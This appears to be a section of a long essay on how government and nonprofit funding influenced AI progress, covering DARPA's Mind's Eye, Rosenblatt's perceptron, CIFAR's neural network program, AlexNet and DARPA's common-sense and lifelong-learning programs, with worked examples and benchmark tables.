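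The software's mistakes are better evidence than its ranking. The methods confused "pick up" with "put down", "dig" with "hold", and "carry" with "walk", as one would expect from software that detects vertical motion, lack of sideways motion, and sideways motion. None of the methods identified the shovel or the box, and most made little use of the order of events. Barbu and colleagues concluded that "none of these methods are, in fact, doing action recognition".

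Some of these same methods had near-perfect scores on older test sets with only a handful of actions. The researchers suspected that the whole field had been tuning its methods to the same few datasets. Many of those datasets also contained shortcuts. For example, software can recognize diving by the blue of the pool, without any information about how a person dives.

### What the program left behind

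In 2015 several of these researchers prepared a large set of the program's videos for release. *Collecting and Annotating the Large Continuous Action Dataset* (Barrett, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes nearly 13 hours of video, with labels for when actions matching each of 24 verbs start and stop. The actors performed the same actions against the same few backgrounds, so software could not use the scenery to guess the verb. Five people labeled all of it, and they often disagreed, especially about when an action began and ended.

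The researchers tested eight methods on two-second clips. The best was right 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Another method, Improved Trajectories, was right 15.6 percent of the time on these clips but 91.2 percent of the time on UCF50, a popular collection of clips showing 50 kinds of action. Part of that drop may have occurred because the people in the two-second clips appeared small and were often not alone. But a drop that large suggests that high scores on popular datasets were weak evidence that software could recognize actions in general.

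This was probably the program's most useful product, because it made the failure of existing methods very clear. The military results were more limited. DARPA reported that contractors had put the software into three prototype smart cameras and demonstrated them to the Army. Colorado State's team finished in the spring of 2013, about halfway through the five-year program DARPA had announced.

Some of the program's researchers continued working on video description. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2013 captioning system by Jason Corso and his colleagues; Corso's group at Buffalo was one of the 12 teams. They also cite a 2013 paper on describing YouTube videos, co-written by Kate Saenko, who had worked on the program's videos at Berkeley. The YouTube paper's title refers to recognizing "arbitrary activities", a more general goal than recognizing 48 verbs. This is some evidence of spillover, though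 these researchers might well have taken up the topic without the program.

The methods that eventually worked came from outside the program. Neural networks replaced hand-designed pipelines like CORTEX, and they needed far more data than DARPA's actors could supply. In 2017, for example, Google's DeepMind released Kinetics, a collection of about 300,000 YouTube clips covering 400 kinds of action.

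General models can now do much of what DARPA asked for in its 2010 announcement. Someone can give Google's Gemini a video of a street market and ask who handed what to whom, or what probably happened while a van blocked the view. Nobody has to build a detector for "exchange" first. The same model can also write code and translate letters, which improving CORTEX would not have made possible.

It is harder to say how much better such a model would do on DARPA's test. Its answers would still differ from some of the human labels, because the labelers disagreed with one another. The videos have also been downloadable for more than a decade, so they may be in the training data of any model that learns from the web. A fair comparison would need newly filmed enactments, because reusing the old videos could repeat the mistake of 2012 on a larger scale.

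### Did Mind's Eye speed anything up?

A supporter could say that DARPA saw the right problem early. It asked for descriptions of events when most vision researchers were sorting pictures into categories, and it insisted that systems handle unfamiliar videos. At least one team also had an idea that has held up. Bruce Draper, who led Colorado State's work, argued in 2011 that nobody could define every object and action in advance, so software should learn from unlabeled video. His group's system found recurring sights and movements by itself and produced reports such as "object view #17 did action #8", and a person then supplied the names. Modern models also learn much from data that nobody has labeled by hand.

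But researchers were already working on the problem when DARPA gave it a memorable description and a budget. Jeffrey Siskind, who worked on the Purdue studies, published a method for labeling videos with six verbs in 1996, and other researchers were generating sentences from video by 2002. Action recognition was also a busy field without DARPA's help. Barbu and colleagues counted 236 papers on it at major vision conferences between 2011 and 2013.

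Comparing Mind's Eye with DARPA's speech contests suggests why it had so little effect. In speech, DARPA had methods that improved steadily with more data, and it tested them for decades with hidden recordings and public scoring rules. In its first year, Mind's Eye tested software on videos the software had already been given. The program's scoring methods were never fully public, and Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders could not repeat its evaluations. It ended just as neural networks were starting to transform computer vision. With ten more years and open tests, it might have helped researchers apply those networks to video sooner.

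Mind's Eye probably brought video captioning forward by a few months at most, mainly by paying people who later worked on it. Its effect on the date of human-level AI is probably too small to measure. Even a perfect score on the 48 verbs would have been an advance in narrow perception, since software that could always tell "give" from "snatch" still couldn't do anything beyond recognizing actions. Gap-filling might have required more general abilities, but the software first had to recognize what was in the video, and in 2013 it usually couldn't.

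## Public grants for neural networks

While DARPA was funding Mind's Eye, a much cheaper Canadian program was supporting neural networks, the kind of software that soon made CORTEX and its rivals obsolete. The US Navy had paid for an early neural network half a century before.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and responds if the total is high enough. The network learns a task by changing its weights in response to examples, not by following rules someone wrote for it.

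Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron. By his account, the laboratory had run the project as internal research for over a year before the Office of Naval Research began supporting it in July 1957. So the government paid for the hardware but did not start this line of work. Brennek (2026), in *The machine that learned too early*, describes the Mark I Perceptron, which had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 intermediate units, and electric motors that turned dials to change the weights.

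### How a perceptron learns

A very small perceptron might have two light sensors and be trained to detect whether the left or right half of a picture is brighter. It multiplies each sensor's reading by a weight and adds the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "right", and otherwise "left". The weights change only after a wrong output. If it wrongly outputs "left", it adds each reading to that sensor's weight, and if it wrongly outputs "right", it subtracts each reading instead.

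| Readings (left, right) | Weights before | Total | Answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | Left (wrong) | 1, 3 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 6 | Right (wrong) | −2, 2 |
| 1, 3 | −2, 2 | 4 | Right (correct) | −2, 2 |
| 3, 1 | −2, 2 | −4 | Left (correct) | −2, 2 |

After two mistakes, the perceptron's weights let it compare the two sides, so it will also be right about new pictures, such as one with readings of 2 and 5. Rosenblatt conjectured, correctly, that if some set of weights gets every example right, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

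For some tasks no such weights exist. One example is a stairway light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each input, *x*₁ or *x*₂, is 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down, and the perceptron responds when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. It has to respond when either switch alone is up, so *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. It must not respond when both are down, so *θ* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so it also responds when both are up, even though the light should be off.

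A "hidden" layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One hidden unit turns on when at least one switch is up, another turns on when both are up, and the output turns on when only the first unit is on. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers could do this, but they did not have a good way to train them.

### The claims of 1958

In July 1958 the Navy presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer, where it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field and answered correctly in 97 of 100 trials. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the New York Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." The newspaper also reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt predicted that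 later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and eventually translate speech.

The demonstration was far from any of this. The simulated perceptron judged pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size placed at random. Rosenblatt later complained about the press coverage, with some reason, since one Oklahoma headline mentioned a Frankenstein monster. But Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, defended the publicity, arguing that a government office needs press releases to keep public support.

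Neural networks now recognize faces and translate speech, more than fifty years after Rosenblatt's forecast. He was right about the approach but badly wrong about the schedule. Lighthill made roughly the opposite error, misjudging the approach but not the schedule.

### How the money ran out

In the 1960s Minsky, who had been at high school with Rosenblatt, set out with Papert to prove what perceptrons could not do. In their 1969 book they analyzed networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending them to more layers would be sterile. Papert later admitted that they were partly motivated by the research money going to neural networks.

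Most of the decline in that funding came before the book that people often blame for ending it. SRI's neural network group ran out of Army money in 1966 and moved on to Shakey. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had switched to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Denicoff's office could typically offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols.

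The Navy also kept funding Rosenblatt. Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which Rosenblatt wrote in March 1971, names the Navy as his program's main sponsor from 1959 to 1970. The program produced 12 doctoral theses and simulated perceptrons with several layers. It also built Tobermory, a large machine that could tell pairs of spoken syllables apart, even with a new speaker. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident that July. A Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants had once totaled hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and blamed the Mansfield Amendment for their loss.

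More money probably would not have changed much. Yovits, who had been the perceptron's main supporter in government, thought that a larger one would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

The training problem took until the 1980s. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) describes the solution as sending the error back through the network for correction. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides for the University of Toronto, contrasts this method, backpropagation, with an obvious but slow one. The slow way is to change one weight slightly, test the network again, and keep the change if it helped. A network with a million weights would need a million tests to try each weight once. Backpropagation compares the output with the correct answer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error *E*.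 It can then adjust all of them together:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*).

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as the weight rises, and *η* is a small step size. If ∂*E*/∂*w* is 0.2 and *η* is 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.02.

Several groups had similar ideas, but the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for funding, so the Navy had helped pay for both the perceptron and the method that overcame its main limitation.

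DARPA then changed its mind about neural networks. According to Alspector and Dietterich, it began a two-year exploratory program in 1988 and extended it to eight years. The networks did clearly better than other methods in tests on speech, sonar and military targets. But in the 1990s, according to Hinton's slides, other learning methods overtook them on datasets of modest size. Funders who lost interest in neural networks at that point were following the evidence they had.

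### Canada's program

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a nonprofit that brings together researchers from different universities to work on a shared subject. Fraser Mustard, a doctor, founded it in 1982 as a "university without walls", according to The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017). Hinton became a fellow in 1987, soon after moving from the United States to the University of Toronto. Sandusky (2024) writes in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that Hinton's support came from CIFAR and NSERC, the federal council that gives research grants in science and engineering. Hinton told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR.

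In 2004 Hinton and his collaborators asked CIFAR for a program on neural networks, which most computer scientists then considered a lost cause. Mel Silverman, a physician who recommended programs to the institute, noticed that the room went quiet when Hinton spoke, and he liked the group's ambition and persistence. CIFAR gave them about $10 million over ten years.

That is about a third of what DARPA spent on Mind's Eye in three years. Per year, it is also less than half of Project MAC's annual budget in the 1960s, before adjusting for inflation. Most of the money was public, since Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that such programs run mainly on federal and provincial funding.

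The program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, connected scattered researchers. Early members included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Yann LeCun of New York University and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. CIFAR runs its programs for five years at a time, and its *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. A company would have had difficulty justifying the 2008 renewal to its shareholders.

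Governments sometimes end research grants early. In 2018 Ontario agreed to give CIFAR $4 million a year for five years, but a new provincial government stopped after the first payment, when neural networks were already famous.

### Learning from rewards

American grants meanwhile supported reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Rewards often come late, which makes learning difficult. A backgammon program receives its result only at the end of the game, after dozens of moves, and must then determine which of them helped.

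Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed a method that learns from the program's own changing expectations. Let *V*(*s*) be the program's estimate of how well things will go from situation *s*. After each move to a new situation *s*′, with reward *r*, the program updates the old estimate:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α* × [*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

The step size *α* controls how far the estimate moves, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Suppose the program estimates a 60 percent chance of winning, makes a move, and then estimates 70 percent. With *α* at 0.1, *γ* at 1 and no reward yet, it raises the first estimate to 61 percent without waiting for the end of the game.

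Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, credit NSF programs in robotics, AI and cognitive science with supporting Barto, but give no sums. They date the work to the 1990s, but it began at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s with Air Force money. Industry also contributed. Sutton was working for the telephone company GTE when he published his main paper on the method in 1988, and a few years later IBM's Gerald Tesauro used the method to build an excellent backgammon program.

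Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, with provincial funding. David Silver earned a doctorate there and later led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. AI companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass a check. Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

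ImageNet is a huge collection of labeled photographs. For the contest, teams received 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories such as "ambulance" and "Siberian husky", and wrote programs to label new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if none matched the label.

The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network now called AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the runner-up had 26.2 percent. Hinton had built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of his students at Toronto. Their best entry used some extra training pictures, but it would still have won without them, at 16.4 percent.

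AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and training it took five or six days on two consumer Nvidia graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. A graphics processor calculates the color of many points on a screen at once. A neural network needs much the same kind of arithmetic, because thousands of its units can multiply and add at the same time.

Who paid for this result? Almost everyone, it turns out.

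- **The dataset.** Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton and continued it at Stanford. Her team's 2009 paper thanks the NSF, several university fellowships, and Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo. The categories came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that the Office of Naval Research had helped to start.
- **The students.** They worked at a public university, in a laboratory with NSERC and CIFAR support. Sutskever also had a fellowship from Google.
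- **The earlier research.** AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner at Japan's public broadcaster around 1980, and LeCun developed the modern version at AT&T.
- **The chips.** People who play video games paid for most of their development. Nvidia's tools for using them in other work drew on Brook, a Stanford project with funding from DARPA, the Energy Department and chip companies.

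Better image labeling immediately made companies more willing to spend on AI, though how far it counts as progress toward general AI is a separate question. In March 2013, Google bought the startup that Hinton had founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* describes an exodus of Canadian students and professors to American companies.

### From photographs to language models

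AlexNet could not read a sentence. The path to language models ran through other work, some of it older:

| Step | Where | Main funding |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | San Diego and Carnegie Mellon | US Navy and a private foundation |
| Neural language model, 2003 | Montreal | Public (Canada) |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Toronto | Mostly public, plus gaming hardware |
| Neural translation of whole sentences, 2014 | Google and Montreal | Private and public |
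| Attention, 2014 | Montreal | Mostly public (Canada) |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Private |
| GPT models, from 2018 | OpenAI | Private |

Bengio's group designed the 2003 model to handle unfamiliar word sequences better than n-gram models. The network gives each word a list of numbers, and words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. After training on "the nurse will call", it can assign a reasonable probability to "the doctor will call".

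Attention was developed for machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. With attention, the network calculates how much weight to give every word in the original for each new word it produces. The transformer relies on attention throughout and does not have to process text one word at a time, so it can make full use of parallel chips.

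Public money therefore supported many of the main ideas until about 2014, and private money paid for nearly everything that made the models large. Some people did both publicly and privately funded work. Sutskever co-wrote Google's 2014 translation paper and co-founded OpenAI the following year.

### Patient money and its critics

Neural networks give defenders of public research an unusually good argument. They were unfashionable from the late 1990s until about 2010, and most companies had little reason to pay for them because other methods worked better on the datasets they had. A handful of professors kept studying them anyway, largely on public salaries and grants, and trained the students who knew how to use larger datasets and faster chips when they arrived. In his slides, Hinton describes thirty years of government-funded basic research leading to breakthroughs in speech in 2009, images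 in 2012 and translation in 2014. He was addressing a university that stood to gain from more such funding, but his outline is accurate.

Research on neural networks was cheap in those years. AlexNet, for example, used two graphics cards. The field lacked people willing to spend their careers on it, and a small grant can matter a great deal in that situation. If money had been the main constraint, CIFAR's $10 million could hardly have changed the date of human-level AI. A grant that small is also easier to replace, since a single wealthy donor could have given the same amount.

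Critics can also point to governments' other spending on AI. Strategic Computing alone cost a hundred times as much as CIFAR's program. If it and ARPA's earlier grants drew talented students away from neural networks, CIFAR only made up for some of the damage. This objection is strong for the 1970s and early 1980s but weaker after 1988, when DARPA began to pay for neural networks itself. Alspector and Dietterich report that DARPA started a second program, on deep learning, in 2009, three years before AlexNet.

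The strongest argument against crediting CIFAR is that cheap gaming chips would have revived neural networks anyway. The ideas were in published papers, and anyone with a graphics card could try them. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a contest for recognizing traffic signs, without needing the Canadian program. Google also started a large neural network project in 2011, before the ImageNet result.

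Neither example shows that private money would have been enough. The Lugano institute belonged to two public universities, and Ng, who helped start Google's project, had been a member of the CIFAR program. If CIFAR's program had not existed but the professors had kept their jobs, someone would probably have produced a result like AlexNet within a year or so. But the delay could easily have been several years without any public support for neural networks after 1986, including salaries and students.

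The contest scores give a rough check on that second figure. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. At that pace the older methods would have needed more than four years to get from 25.8 to 15.3 percent, and by 2012 they had stopped improving. But a delay in image recognition might not have delayed language models by as much. Chips would have kept getting faster, so whoever revived neural networks in, say, 2016 could have scaled them up more quickly than people did after 2012.

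The case for public money is much harder to make after 2012. Canada's 2017 budget gave CIFAR $125 million for a national AI strategy, more than twelve times the cost of the original program. According to Hinton's slides, new graduates in deep learning could by then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in industry, and one planned use of public and corporate money in Toronto was extra pay to keep them. The extra pay may have been good for Toronto, but much of the money would have been spent competing for people who were going to do AI research anyway.

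### The survivorship problem

People remember CIFAR's program because neural networks worked, which makes the funding look wiser than it was. To judge whether long-term funding for unfashionable ideas is good policy, we would also need to count the ideas that received such funding and failed. If a government makes fifty grants of $10 million and only one succeeds, that success cost $500 million rather than $10 million, though it may still be a bargain.

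Other long-term bets on unusual approaches have failed. Japan's Fifth Generation was one, and it had far more money than CIFAR's program. Even Hinton's group did not eventually succeed with the method it was best known for in the 2000s, training a network one layer at a time before adjusting the whole. Alspector and Dietterich call one such network the best example of deep learning in 2009, but say that the field has since relied mostly on plain backpropagation, which dates from the 1980s. Because CIFAR had backed a group of people, they were free to change methods.

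Taufer and colleagues, who wrote for an association of computing researchers with an interest in more funding, argue that governments should support a broad range of basic AI research because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from. This is a better argument than pointing to Hinton or Barto, since it assumes that most of the funded projects will fail. Rosenblatt's Navy contract supported such a range. Besides perceptrons, his program studied memory in cats, a way to detect faint laser signals, and whether extracts from trained rats' brains could change other animals' behavior. In his final report, Rosenblatt described a theory of memory networks as probably the program's most important theoretical contribution and gave multilayer perceptrons half a sentence.

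## DARPA's programs for common sense and lifelong learning

By 2018 neural networks were the most popular method in AI, and DARPA began funding what it thought had to come next. This time the agency openly aimed at general abilities. It wanted machines that had common sense about the everyday world and machines that could keep learning after they were deployed.

### The AI Next campaign

DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced the AI Next campaign in September 2018. DARPA (2018) divided AI into three waves. In the first, people wrote rules for machines to follow, and in the second, machines learned statistical patterns from data. Second-wave systems needed a lot of good data, adapted badly to change and could not explain their results. DARPA wanted a third wave of systems that would recognize new situations and adapt to them.

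John Everett, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in CNNMoney's *The Pentagon is investing $2 billion into artificial intelligence* (2018), "We think we can accelerate two decades of progress into five years." He called machine learning "remarkably inefficient" and said a robot told to "pick up the living room" would not know what that meant or which things to pick up.

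DARPA put the campaign's cost at more than $2 billion. Walker, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, described an "almost $2 billion plan" over five years that covered all the agency's AI investments. Much of this was not new money. Cornillie, in *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence’s ‘Valley of Death’?*, reports that DARPA already expected to spend $448 million on AI in fiscal 2019, up from $307 million two years earlier. Five years at the 2019 rate comes to $2.24 billion, so DARPA could have kept its promise without increasing spending further. Compared with five years at the 2017 rate, the campaign added only about half a billion dollars.

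The money also went to about 50 programs, according to DARPA's *AI Next*, including work on faster security clearances. Machine Common Sense and Lifelong Learning Machines were the most relevant to general capability.

### Testing software like a baby

Common sense is the background knowledge that people seldom state. It lets someone answer at once whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called the absence of common sense perhaps the most significant barrier between narrow AI and more general, human-like systems.

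Others had tried to give machines common sense. The Cyc project had spent 35 years writing it down as logical statements, but its rigid definitions never quite matched what people meant. Since 2010, a Carnegie Mellon program called NELL had collected 120 million statements from the Web, such as which team won which trophy. It could look up answers but do little reasoning with them. Gunning, who started Machine Common Sense, judged that neither approach had produced a widely useful service.

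DARPA asked for two kinds of system in its call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018). One would learn from experience, like a child, and within four years would match the abilities of an 18-month-old. The other would learn by reading the Web, like a librarian, and would have the general knowledge of an average American adult.

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. A baby who sees a ball roll behind a screen and vanish will usually look longer than one who sees it come out the other side, which suggests that the baby expected the ball to still exist. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this "violation-of-expectation" method for DARPA. They tested AI programs on short computer-generated videos, and the programs classified each video as plausible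 or implausible.

In one test, an object crosses a room in which two screens stand with a gap between them. In the impossible version it goes behind the first screen and comes out from behind the second without ever crossing the gap. The evaluators varied four things:

- the object's path (straight across, toward or away from the viewer, or thrown in an arc)
- whether the event was possible
- whether there were any screens
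- whether the software had trained on that object

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. If a system fails only when the object is unfamiliar, for example, its problem is generalization rather than memory for hidden things. The evaluators also left some shapes and movements out of the training tools, which could produce only possible scenes. This was much better than the first tests in Mind's Eye, which had reused training videos.

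DARPA set its final targets as percentages of a list of infant milestones. Systems were to match human expectations on 80 percent of the milestones and solve practical problems on 50 percent. They also had to learn about newly introduced objects to a standard of 80 percent, and about new places and agents (people, animals or anything else that acts toward a goal) to a standard of 50 percent.

Partway through the program, the systems did better when nothing hid the object and when it moved in a straight line. All of them mistook possible events for impossible ones more often than the reverse. Moore and colleagues gave no overall scores, so we can't tell from their paper whether any team was close to the targets.

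Results on agents were also mixed. When another of the program's evaluation teams gave the same six tests to 11-month-old babies and three leading neural networks, the babies expected agents to act rationally toward goals, but the networks did not. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) concluded from a similar test that a system needs some representation of how agents plan, whether built in or learned. Moore, one of the program's evaluators, later gave a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he billed as a post-mortem, on weaknesses of current AI that the program had exposed. This suggests that nobody had built a system that convincingly matched a toddler's common sense.

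Company models did no better at first. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google language model, on written versions of infant experiments. LaMDA performed at chance across the perception tasks. It could handle an object moving behind a curtain, but not several objects coming and going, which five-month-olds can follow.

In 2025, Meta researchers tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned by predicting the hidden parts of ordinary videos. It picked the impossible event in about 98 percent of pairs in IntPhys, the physics test whose format DARPA's evaluators had adapted. V-JEPA predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel, an approach that Gunning had singled out as promising in 2018. But leading models still did little better than guessing on a harder version that Meta released the same year.

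### The questions that were too easy

For the librarian, DARPA chose five sets of multiple-choice questions from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The questions covered what happens next in a scene (one set in words and one with pictures), the most likely explanation for an event, the use of everyday objects, and social behavior. DARPA wanted systems to answer 50 percent of hidden questions correctly in the first year, then 60, 70 and finally 80 percent.

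DARPA chose these targets before four of the five sets were complete. The sets on explanations and everyday objects turned out to have two choices per question, so random guessing could have met the first-year target.

The program's final target for SWAG, the one finished set, was out of date even sooner. On October 11, 2018, eight days before DARPA published its call, Google researchers released a paper on their language model BERT, which beat the target with a score of 86 percent. The previous best was 59 percent, and a human expert scored 85.

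BERT's score partly reflected a flaw in SWAG. A computer had written the wrong endings, and BERT could often detect them without reading the beginning of the story. When researchers showed it only the four possible endings, it still chose the right one about 75 percent of the time. In 2019 the researchers replaced SWAG with HellaSwag, whose wrong endings they had selected to fool BERT-like models.

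Models soon did well on the harder questions too. In March 2021, less than two years after the program's planned start, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington released UNICORN, a model that scored above 80 percent on all four text sets.

| Questions | Guessing | Best model when the set came out | UNICORN, 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens next (HellaSwag) | 25% | 47% | 94% | 96% |
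| Likeliest explanation | 50% | 69% | 87% | 91% |
| Everyday objects | 50% | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Social behavior | 33% | 65% | 83% | 84% |

Systems reached 80 percent on the picture questions around the same time, but did worse when they also had to pick the right reason for their answer.

DARPA can claim some of the credit for UNICORN because Yejin Choi, who helped build it, led one of the program's research groups. But UNICORN was a further-trained version of T5, a network with 11 billion weights that Google had already trained on text from the Web. The DARPA-funded researchers contributed questions and ways to train on them, but most of UNICORN's knowledge came from Google's earlier training.

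OpenAI's GPT-3 was probably a bigger step toward general capability than UNICORN, despite its lower scores. In 2020 it got 83 percent on the everyday-objects questions after seeing only a few examples, whereas UNICORN had trained on many thousands of commonsense questions. OpenAI warned that GPT-3 might have seen some of the answers in its training text. By 2023 GPT-4 got 95 percent on HellaSwag, about the same as people, and could also write programs and discuss tax law.

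### Why networks forget

DARPA's other program dealt with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Suppose a very small network predicts how many minutes late a bus will be by adding one weight if it is raining and another if it is rush hour. During a wet month, it trains only on rainy rush hours, when the bus is 10 minutes late, and both weights settle at 5. A dry month follows, in which the bus is 8 minutes late at rush hour. The rain input is now always zero, so training changes only the rush-hour weight, from 5 to 8. When the rain returns, the network predicts a rush-hour delay of 13 minutes, although it used to predict the correct 10.

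The network could have represented both facts, since weights of 2 for rain and 8 for rush hour would have been correct all along. It forgot what it had learned from the wet month because nothing in the dry month's data preserved it.

One remedy, experience replay, mixes old examples in with the new ones. In this case it would lead the network to 2 and 8. Another is to protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, by training the network to minimize

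*E*(new task) + *λ* × Σ *Ω*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)².

Here *E* is the error on the new task, *w*ᵢ* is a weight's value after the old tasks, *Ω*ᵢ is how important that weight was to them, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the protection. The network forgets the old tasks if *λ* is too low and can't learn the new one if it is too high. DeepMind published a well-known method of this kind in 2017, before DARPA's research teams started work.

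### Lifelong Learning Machines

The program manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in I-Connect007's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* that she wanted "paradigm-changing approaches" rather than small improvements. According to Baker, New and colleagues (2023) in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, a system had to keep learning from a changing series of tasks, use what it learned on one task to do better on others, and continue doing both indefinitely with limited memory and time.

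Five teams built systems for different simulations, including indoor searches, drone flights, driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators measured, among other things, how much skill a system lost on old tasks and how it compared with a "single-task expert", a network trained on only one task. They chose not to rank the teams, which was reasonable because the simulations were so different. But this left the program without an equivalent of the public scores that had pushed speech researchers toward better methods.

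The driving team, at HRL Laboratories in California, borrowed ideas from biology such as reflexes, the growth of new neurons, and the strengthening of memories during sleep. In an early test reported in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), the ordinary network lost about 12 points on old tasks, on a 100-point scale, while HRL's system with six of its components lost only 1.6. But the ordinary network had performed 8 percent better than the single-task experts and HRL's system 19 percent worse, so HRL's system remembered more partly because it was learning less.

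HRL later did much better. It wrote in its final report that the full system outperformed single-task experts by about 25 percent and learned about 7.5 times as efficiently in simulated driving across different weather, vehicles and sides of the road. These results exceeded key program targets.

For the last evaluation, all five teams used the same 18 tasks in grid worlds no larger than 10 by 10 squares. The systems had to cross mazes, avoid lava and moving obstacles, fetch a yellow key, or unlock a door. Each team was to run 100 simulated lifetimes, with the tasks in random order and no labels to identify them. This was a careful test of lifelong learning, but the tasks were tiny compared with what language models were already doing in 2022.

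Companies mostly avoided the problem rather than solving it. They train a language model on a shuffled mixture of subjects, which is like training the bus network on wet and dry days together. When someone later gives the model an unfamiliar task, the instructions and examples go into its input. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps its earlier skills, but it loses what it learned from the input once that text is removed. In their 2025 definition of AGI, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Developers can let a model save notes, which helps, but a model that learned a job this way would have to keep rereading them.

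### Which goals are met

| Program goal | Status | Who achieved it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on the question sets | Met by about 2021 | Researchers at the Allen Institute and elsewhere, mostly by adapting networks that companies had trained |
| An average adult's general knowledge | Met | Companies, with large language models |
| An 18-month-old's grasp of objects, agents and places | Partly met | Meta, on simple physics tests, by predicting video |
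| Learning new tasks without losing old ones | Met in small simulated worlds | DARPA's teams, by replaying examples and protecting weights |
| The same ability in general-purpose models | Partly met | Companies, by mixed training and by putting new tasks in the input |

The DARPA teams' main success was in lifelong learning, a problem that companies could postpone. On common sense, the second-wave methods that DARPA had judged inadequate achieved much more than the agency expected. Training machines on much of the Web prepared them for a surprising number of eventualities, although Walker had said that training a machine for every one was impossible.

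### Two decades in five years

The five years in Everett's claim ended in September 2023, and as a forecast about the pace of AI, it looks good. GPT-4 came out that March. In May, researchers at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere presented TidyBot, a robot that used an OpenAI language model to infer where people wanted their things put. In real-world tests, it correctly put away 85 percent of the objects, a performance close to picking up the living room.

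The pace of progress also surprised experts. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in a similar survey the year before. There is no standard measure of "two decades of progress", but Everett was closer to right than people who expected the slow improvement of the previous twenty years to continue.

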